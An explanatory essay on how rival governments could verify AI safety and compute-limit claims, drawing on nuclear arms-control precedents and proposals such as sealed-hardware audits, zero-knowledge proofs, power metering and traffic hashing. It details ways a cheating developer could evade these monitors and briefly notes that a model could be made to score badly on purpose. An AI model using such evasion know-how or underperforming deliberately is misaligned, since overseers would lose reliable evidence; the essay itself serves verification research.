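Governments will probably resist independent checks on their AI more than any other part of an agreement, because the evidence for a safety claim often contains secrets. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tells American officials that its new model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon in any of its tests. The officials can't rely on this, since a laboratory that had skipped the tests could say the same. The laboratory could convince them by handing over the model, the test questions and the logs, but the model and the questions are secrets it wants to keep. An American company would be just as reluctant to hand over this evidence to Beijing.

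Verification researchers look for procedures that would let officials confirm a safety claim and learn little else. American and Soviet scientists faced the same problem with nuclear weapons and solved parts of it while their governments were still rivals.

### What nuclear rivals showed each other

| Case | What they shared | What they withheld | Why it was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks against unauthorised use, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of the locks | Warhead designs | The locks were simple and both sides gained |
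| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Access to a test site and the power of one explosion | The design of the bomb | Scientists could measure the explosion from a nearby hole |
| Laboratory exchanges, from 1992 | Ways to guard and measure nuclear material | Warhead designs | Both governments feared theft |
| Open Skies flights, from 2002 | Aerial photographs | Any detail finer than the agreed resolution | The host could inspect the cameras first |

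Sharing the idea of locks on nuclear weapons was the easiest case, because nobody had to check anything. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them.

The Joint Verification Experiment is closer to the AI problem. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and did not ratify the treaty. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. To find how powerful each explosion was, they ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. Such cables could also pick up electrical signals from the bomb, so the inspection rules the two governments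 signed in 1990 let the host country block those signals. The treaty came into force that December.

The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their staff then improved how Russian sites guarded and accounted for nuclear material, and a programme on warhead safety ran from 1994 to 2005. American laboratories began a similar exchange with China in 1994. It ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. An AI exchange could end the same way if one country accused another of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

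The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let more than 30 countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph it. The cameras could make out objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to recognise a tank. Bucknall and colleagues note that the host country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. The United States left in 2020, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad among other complaints, and Russia left a year later. The countries had found it easier to agree on the cameras than on where the aircraft could go. Someone inspecting AI development could likewise have a perfect instrument but no access to the right building.

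### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their shape. AI models are harder to count because a model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, so finding the original doesn't rule out other copies. Developers also change their models and the software around them constantly, so a test passed in March may not apply to the version sold in April.

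Chips are a better equivalent of warheads, because they are scarce, need a lot of electricity and can't be copied. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is much more dual-use than nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, while a data centre could train a dangerous model one month and run a hospital's chatbot the next. An inspector therefore has to learn what the chips did as well as how many there are.

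AI secrets are also easier to steal than nuclear ones. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so an inspector's promise of discretion is less reassuring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this rule, but its draft treaty would pass every report and inspection result, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments.

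According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a discouraging precedent for AI verification, which would need to process far more data.

### Audits in a sealed environment

One proposal is to run the test on hardware that neither side can look into and release only the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and the processor runs the test and signs a record of what it ran. An American auditor could test a Chinese laboratory's model this way without seeing the model or showing the laboratory the questions.

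The weakness is the processor, because its maker, or anyone who finds a flaw in it, could forge the signature or read the secrets. A British institute might accept this risk with an American chip, but a Chinese ministry probably would not. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

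Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and has drafted a system in which neither government has to trust the other's chips. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The system would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's cables hash all the traffic that enters and leaves groups of AI machines. The inspecting government receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic itself.
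2. The inspecting government later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
3. Each government's own computer there checks the data against the hash, repeats the declared work and looks for forbidden uses.
4. The computers release a verdict only if they agree, over a link that both governments can watch.

This would show that the sampled work was what the operator had declared, such as an approved model answering permitted questions. By default, the inspecting government would learn only that there was no problem. A computer rigged to cheat could still leak one bit of information each time it was made to disagree, so the two governments would agree on a maximum number of disagreements. Stealing Llama's weights this way would take more than six trillion disagreements, but a single one could reveal the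 answer to a yes-or-no question.

A cheat would probably avoid the computers and run a hidden cable around the devices, or swap the devices during construction. Cankaya relies on guards and surprise inspections to prevent this. He also warns that a mismatch could come from a stray cosmic ray as easily as from a violation, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it. Most of the design's parts are already on sale, but it is still a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that audits strong enough to catch active deception, including surprise visits and destructive testing of hardware, are not yet feasible.

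### Proving a test result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. A developer could use one to prove that its model got a certain test score while keeping the model secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed such a proof to work in this order:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
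2. The developer sends a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights and prevents it from changing them later.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them.
4. The developer runs the model on them and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

The order matters because a developer that knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them. By default the score is the model's perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for limits, so in principle a Chinese company could prove that a secret model was within an agreed perplexity limit. This would not resolve Kaplan's objection that a developer can make a strong model score badly on purpose, because the model would really have received the bad score.

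The auditor learns the model's score and nothing about its weights, but the developer sees the test texts. This is fine for ordinary prose, which can be public, but not for secret questions about pathogens, so a sealed environment is better for weapons tests.

The proof also applies only to the committed model. A company could commit to a harmless model and use another, unless somebody checks that they are the same. It could also commit to a "hollow" model, which has the declared size but weights chosen so that it does no more computation than a much smaller one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a proof for such a model is still valid. A data centre could therefore appear to be fully occupied with declared work while most of its chips did something else.

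The main obstacle is computing time. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to prove the main calculations of a 13-billion-parameter model for one text of 512 tokens. A test with 1,000 such texts would take one chip about 36 hours. Proofs are getting faster, and Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one chip would need about 16 days to prove a transcript of 73 million tokens, roughly the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, the British test network. Many chips could share the work, but the leading models are much larger than the ones in these examples.

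### Counting computing power

To check how much computing a data centre did, a government could meter its power supply. The operator can't easily forge the readings, and they reveal little about its models. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone are a weak check. The energy needed for one operation depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying and how precisely it stores them. On the Nvidia A100 chip they tested, this energy varied by a factor of two even within one number format. An operator could therefore do the declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for hidden work.

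In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in its declared number format over the same period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster format. The researchers built a cheating schedule that hid at least 41 percent. The worst case falls to 5.9 percent if the inspector can repeat the declared work and hold the operator to strict running conditions.

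Even 5.9 percent could matter across a whole country. Suppose each data centre could perform 10^26 operations during an inspection period, and that the A100 result holds for an entire building. Seventeen such centres could then hide 10^26 operations between them, though the operator would have to combine the scattered work into one model, which is difficult.

Inspectors could also look for training itself. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that the work of answering users' questions is compartmentalized, meaning roughly that it divides into separate parts, and that the work of training a frontier model cannot be. An inspector might then confirm that no frontier training took place, without learning which questions the model answered.

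Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that monitor the traffic between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence agencies.

A state that cheated would have to defeat all of these methods. Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but their success depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are. Under China's vague secrecy laws, an engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would take an enormous risk, and an American with access to classified work would also risk prosecution. *Verification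 for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about the technology. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked.

### One claim, from declaration to check

Before anyone could check a developer's claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, an agreement would have to define the claim's terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a limit can apply to total operations or to processing speed, and that the agreement must specify which types of chip to track.

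An inspector might be able to check a developer's claim that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations, without learning any secrets, from the number of chips and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. A cluster of 16,384 of them, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1, would need about 70 days at full speed to reach 10^26. If the inspector knew that the cluster had run for only 50 days, the claim would be true regardless of what the chips had computed, unless the developer had used other machines or a faster format.

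If a cluster had run for a year, an inspector would need to know what it did. Repeating the whole run would be extremely expensive and would not settle the question, because two honest runs with different random starting points produce different weights (*SciCheck*, 2026). However, the inspector can reproduce a few steps almost exactly from a recorded starting point.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a check based on samples. Before training, the developer publishes the limit of 10^26 and a single hash that covers the limit, the model's design, its starting weights and its data. The inspector then picks random examples from the data, and the developer must prove that it carried out one training step on them, which ties the published hash to real computation.

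During training, the developer's chips hash their intermediate results. A device that the inspector controls hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't simply invent a run. The inspector picks some steps and, within them, random numbers from the calculations. The developer must prove that those numbers match the hashes and are correct. If a cheat has falsified 1 percent of the numbers in a calculation and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of missing the fraud is

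0.99^k

That chance is about 1 in 100 with 459 checks, and about 1 in 10^20 with the 4,605 checks that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

The proofs also carry a running total. If F(t) is the number of operations up to step t, then

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t

and the developer can produce a valid proof only while F(t) is no more than 10^26.

| What the inspector sees | What the inspector does not see |
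|---|---|
| The limit and the running total | The training recipe |
| Hashes of the weights and data | The weights and data |
| Hashes of the traffic between machines | Its contents, or traffic inside each machine |
| The number of layers and the approximate size of the model | The rest of its design |
| A final proof of about 200 kilobytes | Work on machines outside the scheme |

The last row shows the most serious gap. A developer could prove that a declared run stayed under the limit while training a stronger model elsewhere, or it could continue training the declared model in a building nobody inspects. To rule that out, an inspector would need the power meters, the other sources of evidence and a reliable list of data centres. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or a common type of model that uses only part of its network for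 each token.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away, in mid-2029. These estimates depend on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof even for a model with a million parameters, and they acknowledge that failure at this step would force a redesign. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

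Until then, inspectors would have to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Inspections are also the most intrusive method, and governments would have to accept them in the years when they trust each other least.

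### Building the tools together

Rivals could at least develop verification tools together now. Bucknall and colleagues think this is among the safer kinds of joint research because verification mostly tests what a developer has already claimed. An evaluator might try to discover what data a model was trained on, while a verifier would check whether it was trained on a named dataset. A better way to count operations also does not make anyone's model more capable. Working together also helps because a government is unlikely to trust a tool that its rival built alone.

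Some checks could still reveal secrets. Mathematical proofs about how a system behaves could reveal properties that its developers did not know about, and engineers who build checks into a chip have to understand the chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that devices independent of the chip's design could avoid some of this exposure. The network devices in Cankaya's plan are an example.

A tool with a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance could do more damage than no tool, because the other side would rely on false results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws. Open development would also keep most of the software outside American export controls.

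Cryptography offers evidence for and against this remedy. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to submit designs for a new encryption standard and to attack each other's. In 2000 it chose a Belgian design from 15 serious candidates, and governments and banks around the world still use it. But in 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The design was public, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could hold a secret key that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden revived suspicion that the NSA held such a key.

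Developing monitoring tools openly helps only if somebody can act on a warning. Two governments could agree in advance to suspend a tool whenever a credible expert reported a flaw. A government that wanted to cheat might then report false flaws to escape monitoring, so the agreement would also need a substitute for the suspended tool, such as more frequent visits while engineers investigated.

Published code does not show what a device in a data centre is running. The governments could build more devices than they need and let each side choose some at random to take apart. Whoever planted a backdoor in the hardware would have to put it in many devices to be confident of using it, which would make the other side more likely to open one of them.
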